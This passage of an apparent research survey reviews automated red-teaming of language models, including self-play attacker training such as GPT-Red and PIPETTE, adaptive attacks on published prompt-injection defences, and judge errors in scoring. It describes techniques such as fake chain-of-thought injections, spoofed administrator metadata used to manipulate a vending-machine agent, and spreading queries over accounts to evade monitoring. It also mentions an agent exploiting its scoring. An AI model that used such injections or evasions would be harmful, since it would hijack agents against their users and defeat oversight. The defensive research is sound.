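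The researchers handled these problems by testing on held-out data, excluding the shortcut from their main comparison and restarting the run that had copied from Claude. These remedies worked, but they mean the search is not fully automatic. If nobody intervened, an agent could spend the rest of its budget on a shortcut and never find the defence's real weakness. In the first safeguard run, about half of the 189 versions came after Claude had begun to exploit the scoring.

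Finally, publishing the results gives attackers better tools. Panfilov and colleagues released their code and all the attack methods the agents discovered. They argue that the potential for serious misuse is limited because the methods need gradient access and are not dramatically stronger than earlier ones. They add that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that secrecy mainly helps attackers who would find them anyway.

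The point about gradient access is reasonable for closed models, but it applies much less to open-weight ones such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard, since anyone who downloads the model can compute its gradients. The claim that the attacks are only modestly stronger also fits poorly with a success rate of 80% where existing methods stayed below 50%. Gautam and colleagues are more cautious. They say they share their findings on frontier models with the affected companies before publication and release their benchmarks under a license for safety research. The ethics statement in *Agent Hacks Agents* mentions isolated test environments but does not mention notifying the makers of the agents or models.

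## Training experiments in which attacker and target learn from each other

The coding agents in AutoRISE and *Claudini* improved their attack programs without changing the weights of the attacker or the target. Training changes those weights, and if the target is trained too, both models can learn from the same successful attack.

### From written lessons to weights

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe a common form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal, and the judge gives each one a score r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then calculates each attack's *advantage*:

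A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of six attacks succeeds, its advantage is about 2.2 and that of each failure is about −0.4. If all six fail, no attack has an advantage over the others, and the attacker learns nothing. A critic could still diagnose those six failures in writing, so written feedback could help most on hard goals.

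In *Red-TTT* (October 2026), Hu, Li and colleagues compared the two ways of learning. Only the attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model, learns. It works on each goal for 15 rounds of eight attempts. After each round, the system updates a small set of extra weights, which it resets before the next goal.

The system gives partial credit for replies that come closer to the goal, so it can still learn when every attempt fails. Since one success is enough, it also concentrates each update on the best attempts instead of rewarding everything above average, and it reuses the best attempts from earlier rounds.

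With 120 attempts per goal, best-of-N succeeded on an average of 55.9% of goals and Red-TTT on 72.4% across 12 combinations of attacker and target. Red-TTT led in every combination, by 9 to 23 percentage points. In a test on Llama 3 8B, best-of-N needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT.

PAIR and TAP, which keep their lessons in the prompt, did worse than best-of-N in all 12 combinations. With the simplest attacker against Llama 3 8B, TAP succeeded on 7% of goals, PAIR on 15%, best-of-N on 49% and Red-TTT on 66%. Written feedback did poorly here, but this may apply mainly to small attackers. Verma's small programming models also did badly when they could see their earlier failures, whereas OpenAI's much stronger attacker did better with sequential queries than with best-of-N.

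Storing lessons in the weights does not guarantee an improvement either. In the same test, using the ordinary GRPO advantage lowered Red-TTT's success rate from 66% to 50%, almost the same as best-of-N. Without the reused attempts, it fell to 46%. The gain therefore depends on several design choices together, which Hu and colleagues tested on only one pair of attacker and target.

The classifier that judged whether an attack succeeded also supplied part of the reward, so the attacker could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Hu and colleagues rescored the simplest attacker's results with a different judge, and Red-TTT still came first, so such mistakes probably do not explain the whole gain.

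### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to alternate between attacker and target. In their system, Self-RedTeam, the model rewrites a request as an attack and then answers it as the target. A judge scores the exchange, and whatever one role gains the other loses. Half of the original requests are harmless, so the target cannot win by refusing everything.

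The researchers prove that the target gives no harmful replies when this kind of game is at equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. Suppose the target scores below zero for a harmful reply and zero for a refusal. Its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero, because it could get zero by always refusing. If any prompt still produced a harmful reply, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the target's average below zero. So no such prompt can exist.

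The proof is simple, but it assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues say may be difficult in practice. The proof also covers only what the judge classifies as harmful.

In the Self-RedTeam experiments, an attacker trained against a learning target produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target, by a measure of similarity in meaning. The attacker with the fixed target gradually settled on a few patterns, such as requests about disinformation campaigns, even when it started from unrelated requests. A learning target seems to reduce this problem, called mode collapse, by making old attacks stop working.

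Self-RedTeam also produced a better defence than training on a fixed list of attacks. The abstract reports a 65.5% improvement on the WildJailbreak benchmark, where the attack success rate fell from 69.5% to 24.0%, but that comparison includes the effect of extra training on ordinary conversations. When both models had this extra training, the rates were 43.2% and 24.0%, a relative improvement of 44%.

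The model trained by self-play was less helpful than the model trained on fixed attacks. It complied with 80.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 89.4%. Liu, Jiang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on one family of models and tested only single messages, so they did not cover agents.

### A round of GPT-Red's training

GPT-Red applies the same idea to agents on a much larger scale. OpenAI published the work in July 2026. The attacker and its targets are separate models, and Wallace and colleagues say that training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind a recent GPT-5 model. Each round has seven steps:

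1. The system chooses an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a target model.
2. It chooses where the attacker may insert text, usually in the result of a tool call, and gives the attacker a harmful goal. It also supplies whatever information a real attacker would need, such as the user's last message.
3. The attacker tries out attacks on the target, revises them and submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
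4. Programs and language models check that the final attack follows the rules. An invalid attack scores 0.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the target continues its task from that point.
6. The system scores both sides. It checks whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the target completed its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the weights of both models.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize an inbox, and the attacker may edit one email to try to make the assistant send a secret key to an outside address. If the attacker also changed how the email tool works, the attack would be invalid, because someone who sends an email cannot do that. Without step 4, the attacker could earn rewards for attacks that nobody could carry out.

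The scoring in step 6 matters because an assistant could avoid every injection by refusing to read email. An assistant that ignores the attack but doesn't finish the summary has still failed its task.

Steps 3 and 7 combine the two ways of learning. Within a round, the attacker learns from the target's replies, which stay in its context. Training on the final score then changes its weights, which can affect both how it investigates a target and what it writes. On the contest scenarios described below, GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more queries.

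In OpenAI's smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate fell when the target learned to resist a technique and rose again when the attacker found another. The attacker began with crude attempts to override instructions and later used more complex attacks. One was a "fake chain of thought", in which the inserted text imitates the target's reasoning so that the target treats it as its own earlier conclusion.

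Targets trained by self-play also became more robust than targets trained against attackers with frozen weights, and they improved faster. When only the attacker trained, it became good at beating its own target but did worse against other targets and was more likely to repeat itself. Wallace and colleagues describe this last result without giving numbers.

Even self-play often led to mode collapse with only one target. The researchers therefore used many targets with different strengths, so that no single technique would work on all of them. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen models, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the others, which suggests it had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

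### GPT-Red's results

The main comparison between GPT-Red and human red-teamers used scenarios from a public prompt injection contest held in late 2025. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*.

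Results for GPT-5.5, the model from which OpenAI trained GPT-Red, help explain this lead. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without querying the target, it did about as well as the human average. It did much better when it could try out its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of the advantage over people therefore comes from repeated access to the target and part from training. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may find kinds of attack or whole scenarios that it would miss.

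The researchers also gave both models ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones. Each model had three runs, and ten tasks are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

Another test targeted a live AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red tried to cut the price of an expensive item to \$0.50, get the agent to order a new item worth over \$100 and offer it for \$0.50, and cancel another customer's order. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three goals on the real agent, using false metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

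The vending machine test is good evidence that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a deployed agent. But OpenAI gave GPT-Red the simulation and a description of the system, which an outsider would have to build or guess. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI disclosed the flaws and that new safeguards were being tested.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had been training models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of fake chain-of-thought attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 on a copy of the contest scenarios, its success rate was below 4%.

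The 4% average cannot be compared directly with the 84% for GPT-5.1, because it is taken over individual attempts, while the 84% is a share of scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 20 attempts would break 56% of scenarios. The true share is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the weakest scenarios, but it could still be well above 4%. However, the test left out protections that OpenAI places around the model, so Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to do worse.

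GPT-5.6 did less well on the strongest attacks and on unfamiliar tasks. Its robustness (the share of attacks it resisted) rose above 50% on these tests, with a high of 89%. Some of the remaining failures may come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors, which the researchers say can keep any model from reaching 100%. Even so, the 0.05% failure rate that Help Net Security reports for GPT-Red's direct injections would, on its own, give a developer a much more favorable impression. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

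### Training and testing with the same attacker

GPT-Red supplied attacks for both GPT-5.6's training and most of its tests, which makes a good score ambiguous. GPT-5.6 may have learned to ignore malicious instructions in general, or only to recognize the way GPT-Red writes them. Any kind of attack that GPT-Red never tries will be missing from both the training and those tests, so the score will not measure how well GPT-5.6 resists it.

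OpenAI reduced this problem by keeping some material out of training:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks | More effective attacks than those in training | Attacks in a different style |
| One dataset from each domain, such as web search | The tasks and scenarios | Other attackers |
| Agentic coding | The whole domain | Other attackers |
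| GPT-Red on the copied contest scenarios | The scenarios, and attacks revised against GPT-5.6 | Other attackers |
| Human attacks from the contest | The attackers and the scenarios | Attacks revised against GPT-5.6 |

For the first split, the researchers measured how often each attack succeeded against a target, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This is harder than a random split, which would put near-copies of the same attack on both sides. The two halves may still share techniques, since a weak attack and a strong one can use the same idea with different skill. Holding out all of agentic coding better tests whether the defence works on unfamiliar tasks.

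All the attacks in the table come from GPT-Red except the human ones. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. But people had written them for earlier models, so this was a static test. None of the five tests shows what happens when an attacker other than GPT-Red studies GPT-5.6 and revises its attacks in response.

Outside testing could fill this gap. Human testers or a model from another developer would approach attacks differently, and could choose goals and scenarios that OpenAI did not think of. It would make sense to include attacks that use images or extend over several turns, because Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on both. The testers could also report the share of scenarios they broke under several limits on the number of attempts, which would be easier to interpret than an average over attempts.

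OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat its tests. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that others must largely accept OpenAI's account of how varied the attacks are, which is based partly on its researchers' own reading of them. The PIPETTE study gives a reason to measure variety more carefully.

### PIPETTE: when more attacks produce a weaker defence

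In November 2026, He and colleagues reported a test of whether a more successful attacker provides better training material. They ran two existing reinforcement-learning attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 tasks for AI agents. For each attacker, they trained a separate copy of the target on every injection that worked. They then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had encountered in training. One was static, and the other two, including TAP, revised their attacks for up to about 250 attempts per task.

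*PISmith* (2026) reports a 95% success rate against GPT-5-nano on a benchmark where static attacks failed completely. PISmith also looked like a better attacker than RL-Hammer. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, it succeeded on 69% of the 560 tasks and found 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and found 4,282.

Yet the target trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack. The strongest of the three test methods succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the target trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second target and a second training method, *imitation*, in which the target learns to copy what it did when there was no attack. They also tested their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the strongest method:

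| Target | Training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

He and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to mode collapse. When an attacker earns the same reward for repeating a technique as for finding a new one, training does little to encourage exploration. For example, an attacker that misleads agents by claiming that the user's task is already complete can reuse that claim on hundreds of tasks. A target trained on these attacks may learn to resist that technique but remain vulnerable to others.

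Both older attackers include measures to encourage variety, but these apply to wording. PISmith rewards less predictable text and reduces this reward once its attacks start to succeed. RL-Hammer can reward attacks for differing from one another, but its attacker earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE-Red instead rewards new techniques. After each successful attack, a language model explains how it misled the target, leaving out details of the task. The system reduces these explanations to 32 basic techniques. A second model then estimates how fully the known techniques explain each new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. With E as this estimate, the extra reward is

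R = success × (1 − E)

A successful attack gets a reward of 0.1 if it mostly repeats known techniques (E = 0.9) and 0.8 if its technique is largely new (E = 0.2). A failed attack gets no reward, so the attacker gains nothing by writing strange but useless text. The system updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, which prevents the attacker from returning to a technique after a break.

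To test their explanation, the researchers measured how well each attacker's techniques accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the early stages. These results fit the idea that the older attackers stopped finding new techniques, but PIPETTE-Red had an advantage because it trained on the same kind of score. Nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgments.

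PIPETTE-Red found the most attacks on Qwen3-4B (8,299) and produced the strongest defence in all four comparisons, so the results do not show that a larger collection is harmful in itself. Variety may explain the stronger defence, although He and colleagues say they have not established it as the only cause.

The evidence against PISmith's collection is also weaker than it appears from the 19 and 11, because only one of the four comparisons showed a large difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), and the results differed by only one or two tasks. On Qwen3-4B, where the sizes differed greatly, PISmith's attacks produced a much weaker defence with reinforcement learning but a slightly stronger one with imitation.

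Forty tasks are too few to establish whether the 20-point difference is real. If the two defences had been tested on separate random samples of 40 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 41 points. Both were tested on the same 40 tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many failures they shared. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the weaker defence failed on the same 11 tasks as the stronger one plus eight more, but quite plausible if the two failed on largely different tasks. Training each target several times would also help, because two training runs on the same attacks can produce different defences.

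Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the tasks were also unusually hard to defend. He and his colleagues chose only tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B, because attacking all 420 available tasks could have taken more than 200,000 runs for each defence. The 19 failures therefore occurred on known weak spots and do not mean that the agent would fall for 47.5% of attacks in ordinary use.

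A low number of hijackings can also hide a loss of usefulness. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks with no attack present. After imitation training on the two older collections, it completed only 15% and 16%. An agent that completes so few tasks is harder to hijack, so part of the apparent gain in safety may have come from this loss of ability.

In their full system, He and colleagues try to avoid this by training the target to check two things before it acts: whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. They also score individual words of the target's output by comparing how likely the words would be if the target had been told to ignore the injection with how likely they would be if it had been told to follow it. With this training, Llama 3.1 8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks and Qwen3-4B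 65%, both slightly more than before.

The full system also worked well on larger models. The stronger of the two adaptive methods hijacked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on 37 of the 40 tasks before training and on four afterwards. But both adaptive methods used an attacker with only 4 billion parameters, and the researchers say that attacks with a larger budget might achieve more.

Unlike GPT-Red, PIPETTE runs for only one round. The attacker trains against a fixed target, and the target then trains on what the attacker found. PIPETTE therefore misses weaknesses that appear only in the trained target. He et al. left further rounds to future work, partly because an attacker facing the stronger target might succeed too rarely to learn anything.

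## Adaptive tests of published defences

A target trained against one attacker may still fail against another. Defences that leave the model unchanged, such as filters, warnings in the prompt and rules learned from past attacks, carry the same risk. Developers often give these defences a static test, using attacks that became well known because they worked on older models. Those attacks are unlikely to hit a weakness specific to the new defence, but an adaptive attacker can look for one directly.

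Even an adaptive attack that fails is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an attacker makes n independent attempts with the same chance of success, p, and all of them fail. The result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with any p up to

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A single successful attack proves that a defence can fail, but after 300 failures the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. That limit applies only to the kinds of attack this attacker tends to write. If it always writes in English, its failures are not evidence about attacks in other languages, and an attacker with mode collapse may have tried one idea 300 times.

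*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from an attacker that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary application code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That record is impressive, but it may not extend to other attackers. The filter in the PIN example would also leak nothing to an attacker that never tried changing the form of the answer.

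### Twelve defences tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations attacked 12 published defences. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The defences were of four types. Some changed the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside text. Some trained the model on known attacks, and others added a separate detector. The last type relied on a secret, such as a hidden key that the model should be able to repeat unless it has followed an injected instruction.

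The researchers used four kinds of adaptive attack and chose whichever seemed most promising for each defence:

- **Gradient-based attacks** need white-box access. The researchers found them unreliable and used them on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** gave the attacker five attempts per session, and it reflected on the target's output and its score after each one. It also received the methodology section of the paper that described the defence.
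- **Search** keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model rewrite the promising ones, using scores and written comments from a critic. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **Human red-teaming** took the form of an online contest with more than 500 participants and \$20,000 in prizes.

Static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections. Attacks found by search succeeded 96% of the time. Against Circuit Breakers, a defence trained to stop jailbreaks, attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded every time.

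The table shows results for seven defences on AgentDojo with two models. "Static" is the success rate of the benchmark's standard attack, and "utility" measures how well the agent does its ordinary work.

| Defence | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
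| Spotlighting (marks off untrusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

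In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the standard attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so the static test would make any defence look perfect. Search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47–81% with one.

The same columns also suggest that a few defences helped. Spotlighting lowered the rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although the researchers conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness. Search results varied widely between runs, so chance may explain part of this drop. PIGuard lowered the rate on all four models in the full test, but it also reduced the utility of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% to 39%.

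Knowing how a defence works helped the attacker but was not essential. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON attributes them to an injection. Against Llama 3.3 70B, search reached a success rate of 76% with no information about MELON and 95% with a full description of it.

The researchers left out defences, such as CaMeL, that make an agent plan all its actions before it reads any outside text. An injection cannot change a plan that already exists, so most of the chosen attacks would certainly have failed. These defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do. But because the study left them out, it does not show that every known defence can be broken.

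### Human contestants and automated search

The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the contestants, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search attack had only one run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search attack.

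The contest results also include success rates, which a count of broken scenarios leaves out. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, compared with 0.4% against the defended version. MELON still failed, but it seems to have made successful attacks much rarer. The estimate is rough because people did not put the same effort into every challenge. With PromptGuard in place, the success rate rose for five of six models, although a filter should not make an agent easier to attack.

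By late 2026, the advantage of human attackers was less clear. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red did better than people on scenarios copied from a contest. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a contest run by the security company Gray Swan now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, this is another static test, because it replays old attacks on new models. The supply of skilled attackers may also have shrunk. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people are able and willing to test frontier models now that the targets are agents and the attacks take more technical skill (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

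### Gemini's defences before and after attackers adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second* compares its results with earlier tests by other researchers. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of adaptation by running the same three attacks twice, first without knowledge of the defence and then with it. In the main scenario, a user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarize a calendar event, and text hidden in the event is meant to make Gemini write the user's passport number where the attacker can read it.

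The three attacks were a version of TAP; Actor-Critic, in which one model proposes injections and another suggests improvements; and Beam Search, which adds random pieces of text and keeps those that make success more likely. The success rate is stricter than usual because it is the share of 500 new conversations in which a single injection, chosen by the attacker, worked.

In the first test, the researchers developed the injections against an undefended model and replayed them against each defence. In the second, they developed them with the defence in place. The table gives the highest rate that any of the three attacks achieved:

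| Defence | How it works | Replayed | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Describes injections to the model, with examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewords untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks statistically unusual text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
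| Self-check | The same model looks for signs of an attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Another model compares the response with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Another model compares the response with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Across the 24 combinations of attack and defence, adapting raised the success rate in 15, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that it fell because some defences gave the attacker poor feedback without removing the underlying weakness. The retrieved-data classifier, for example, appears strong if tested only with adapted attacks, which reached 14.8%, but a real attacker could use the older injections, which reached 68.2%. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and count the higher success rate.

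The Warning and the user-instruction classifier withstood both tests fairly well. Shi and colleagues caution that both defences may be overfitted to this simple scenario, in which the attacker needs a single tool call. A general warning against revealing private data would also hinder users who want to share it.

Google DeepMind then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections. When the researchers replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often. The strongest, TAP, reached 53.6% in an email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario, whose tool was not part of the training. The replayed prompts covered other tools, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the researchers say they would have overestimated the model's robustness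 without the adaptive test. Adding the Warning lowered TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario to 6.2%, which supports their advice to combine several defences.

### A defence that learns from its failures

A more recent defence reflects on failures much as an attacker does. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, describe a system that writes itself a new rule whenever a jailbreak succeeds. It handles each request in four steps:

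1. A classifier names the attack method that the request uses, or labels the request benign.
2. The system retrieves up to two rules for that method, and a model decides whether to refuse.
3. The target replies.
4. A judge scores the reply for harm. If the attack succeeded, the system writes a rule that describes the structure of the attack but not its topic.

One rule can therefore cover many requests. If someone wraps a harmful request in a story within a story, the new rule applies to that structure whatever the request is about.

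Hu and Hooi tested four published jailbreak methods on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. They started with no rules, ran each method separately and sent the attacks in batches of 20. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, each method's success rate fell to almost zero after the first batch.

The overall success rates are hard to reconcile with this account. For three of the methods, the paper reports a rate of 0.1% over the whole run, including the attacks that arrived before the system had any rules. But the system needs a successful attack to learn from, and even one success in 520 would be 0.2%. One judge triggers new rules and another calculates the final rates, so the two may have disagreed, but the paper does not explain the figure.

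More importantly, the paper does not show how the defence performs against an attacker that adapts to the learned rules. The abstract, introduction and conclusion say that the defence remains robust under an "adaptive composite-wrapper attack", but the paper neither describes this attack nor gives a result for it. The four attack methods in the main test have fixed designs and do not respond to the rules.

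The published results therefore support the narrower claim that the system can recognize a jailbreak method it has seen succeed and block it on new topics. This would be useful against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. The results do not establish that the system can stop an attacker that changes its method after each refusal.

An adaptive test would give an attack loop the description of the defence and let it revise its attacks while the defence accumulates rules. The classifier in step 1 is an obvious target. If it mistakes an attack for a benign request, the system applies no rules and learns nothing when the attack succeeds. The test should also measure the effect on ordinary users. After the system had learned rules for all four methods, it refused 9.6% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, up from 3.6%, although the abstract says that refusals do not increase. Hu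 and Hooi blame the classifier for this rise.

*AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that uses rules to detect prompt injections, and reports the developers' own adaptive tests of it. They adapted PAIR and TAP to attack the agent and its monitor at the same time, and wrote other attacks specifically to target the monitor's reasoning.

### How developers report adaptive attacks

A success rate for an adaptive attack means little without the number of attempts and the active safeguards. Developers' reports from 2026 vary in what they include. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives rates per attempt and per scenario, while OpenAI's result for GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 is averaged over attempts and was measured without the outer protections.

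In Google DeepMind's study of agent swarms, Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections around the company's Gemini models. They had teams of agents search for injections, share notes and see one another's best attempts. The attack success rate against the most robust model rose from 13% with 150 queries to 34% at the largest budget, so reporting only the first figure would have made the model look much safer.

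Using a more capable model as the attacker also made every target less resistant. By contrast, Siren, which the researchers describe as the only reproducible open-source adaptive attacker, had a very low success rate even on older models.

The swarm's results may overstate the danger because its attacks were meant to trigger random, mostly harmless tool calls, such as logging a health measurement while the user was booking a tutoring session. A model might follow such an instruction but refuse to steal data. Kurakin and colleagues chose these tool calls to test resistance to injection separately from the ability to recognize harm. They point out that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful result.

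Public contests can be closer to ordinary use than private tests. Fredrikson told Kahn that all models in Gray Swan's public contests have their guardrails on, while its private tests for AI companies sometimes use models without them. Testing without guardrails helps a developer find weaknesses in the model itself, but a customer would also need to know how the complete system performs.

### Are unlimited attackers realistic?

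Defenders can reply that these tests give attackers freedoms they would not have in practice. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists the main obstacles for attackers who query a model to train a copy of it: queries cost money, and providers impose quotas and rate limits, look for suspicious patterns across accounts and enforce their terms of service. Someone attempting hundreds of jailbreaks would face many of the same obstacles. Shi and colleagues deliberately leave rate limits and monitoring out of their tests.

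*The Attacker Moves Second* defends this approach by comparison with cryptography, where a designer assumes that the attacker knows the system and has ample computing power. The aim is to learn whether a defence works at all, not how much it hinders attackers. The researchers accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, but only if that amount is far beyond current technology. By their standard, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours is not secure.

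This standard makes sense for judging a claim that a defence solves the problem, and it supports Panfilov and colleagues' proposal that new defences should have to survive automated search. It is less useful to a company choosing between imperfect defences. A defence that makes attacks 20 times harder may be worth having, especially if the extra attempts give the company's monitoring more chances to detect the attacker.

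Query limits help less against attacks that need few queries. In the AgentDojo test, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. A limit strict enough to stop such searches would also inconvenience ordinary users. Limits would have mattered more in the swarm study, where the larger budget produced many more successes.

Where the attacker makes the queries also matters. A person trying to jailbreak a hosted chatbot has to send every attempt to the provider, which can close the account. Someone planning an indirect injection can practise on their own account or on a private copy of the agent, so the victim's agent receives only the finished attack. Developing a successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash took hundreds or thousands of queries but cost less than \$10, and the attacker could then use it on many people.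 If the model is open-weight, the attacker can practise without any provider seeing the queries.

When *The Attacker Moves Second* tested detectors, the search attack received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which few companies would show to an outsider. A private copy of a system may also lack the filters that protect the real one. These tests are therefore likely to overstate the risk from a casual attacker more than the risk from a well-funded one.

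An attacker can also study defences such as monitoring and account bans. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, OpenAI alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek sent queries through third-party services to avoid detection. A developer that relies on monitoring to make up for a weak model would also need to test the monitoring against an attacker that spreads its queries over many accounts.

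## Studies of judges, success rates and attacker behaviour

When a developer uses an automated attacker to compare defences, measurement errors can make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is. The judge is the most obvious source of error, but the way testers count successes, the instructions they give the attacker and the attacker's own refusals also affect the result.

### What judge errors do to a success rate

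A judge can raise a false alarm, reporting success when the attack failed, or it can miss a real success. Suppose a judge raises a false alarm on 2% of failed attempts and the target is unbreakable. With one attempt per goal, the reported success rate is 2%. With 50 independent attempts, it is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

False alarms therefore make a defence look weaker, and a larger attempt budget makes the problem worse.

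A judge that misses successful attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, but the misses matter less when the attacker has many tries. If 5% of attempts succeed and the judge misses a quarter of the successes at random, the reported chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 85% instead of 92%. The gap is larger if the judge always misses the same kind of success, such as a PIN spelled out in words.

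In an attack loop, judge errors also misdirect the search. If the judge marks a failed attack as a success, the search stops, so the developer receives a useless attack and may never learn of a real weakness. When the judge misses a successful attack, the critic explains a failure that didn't happen, and the proposer abandons the attack.

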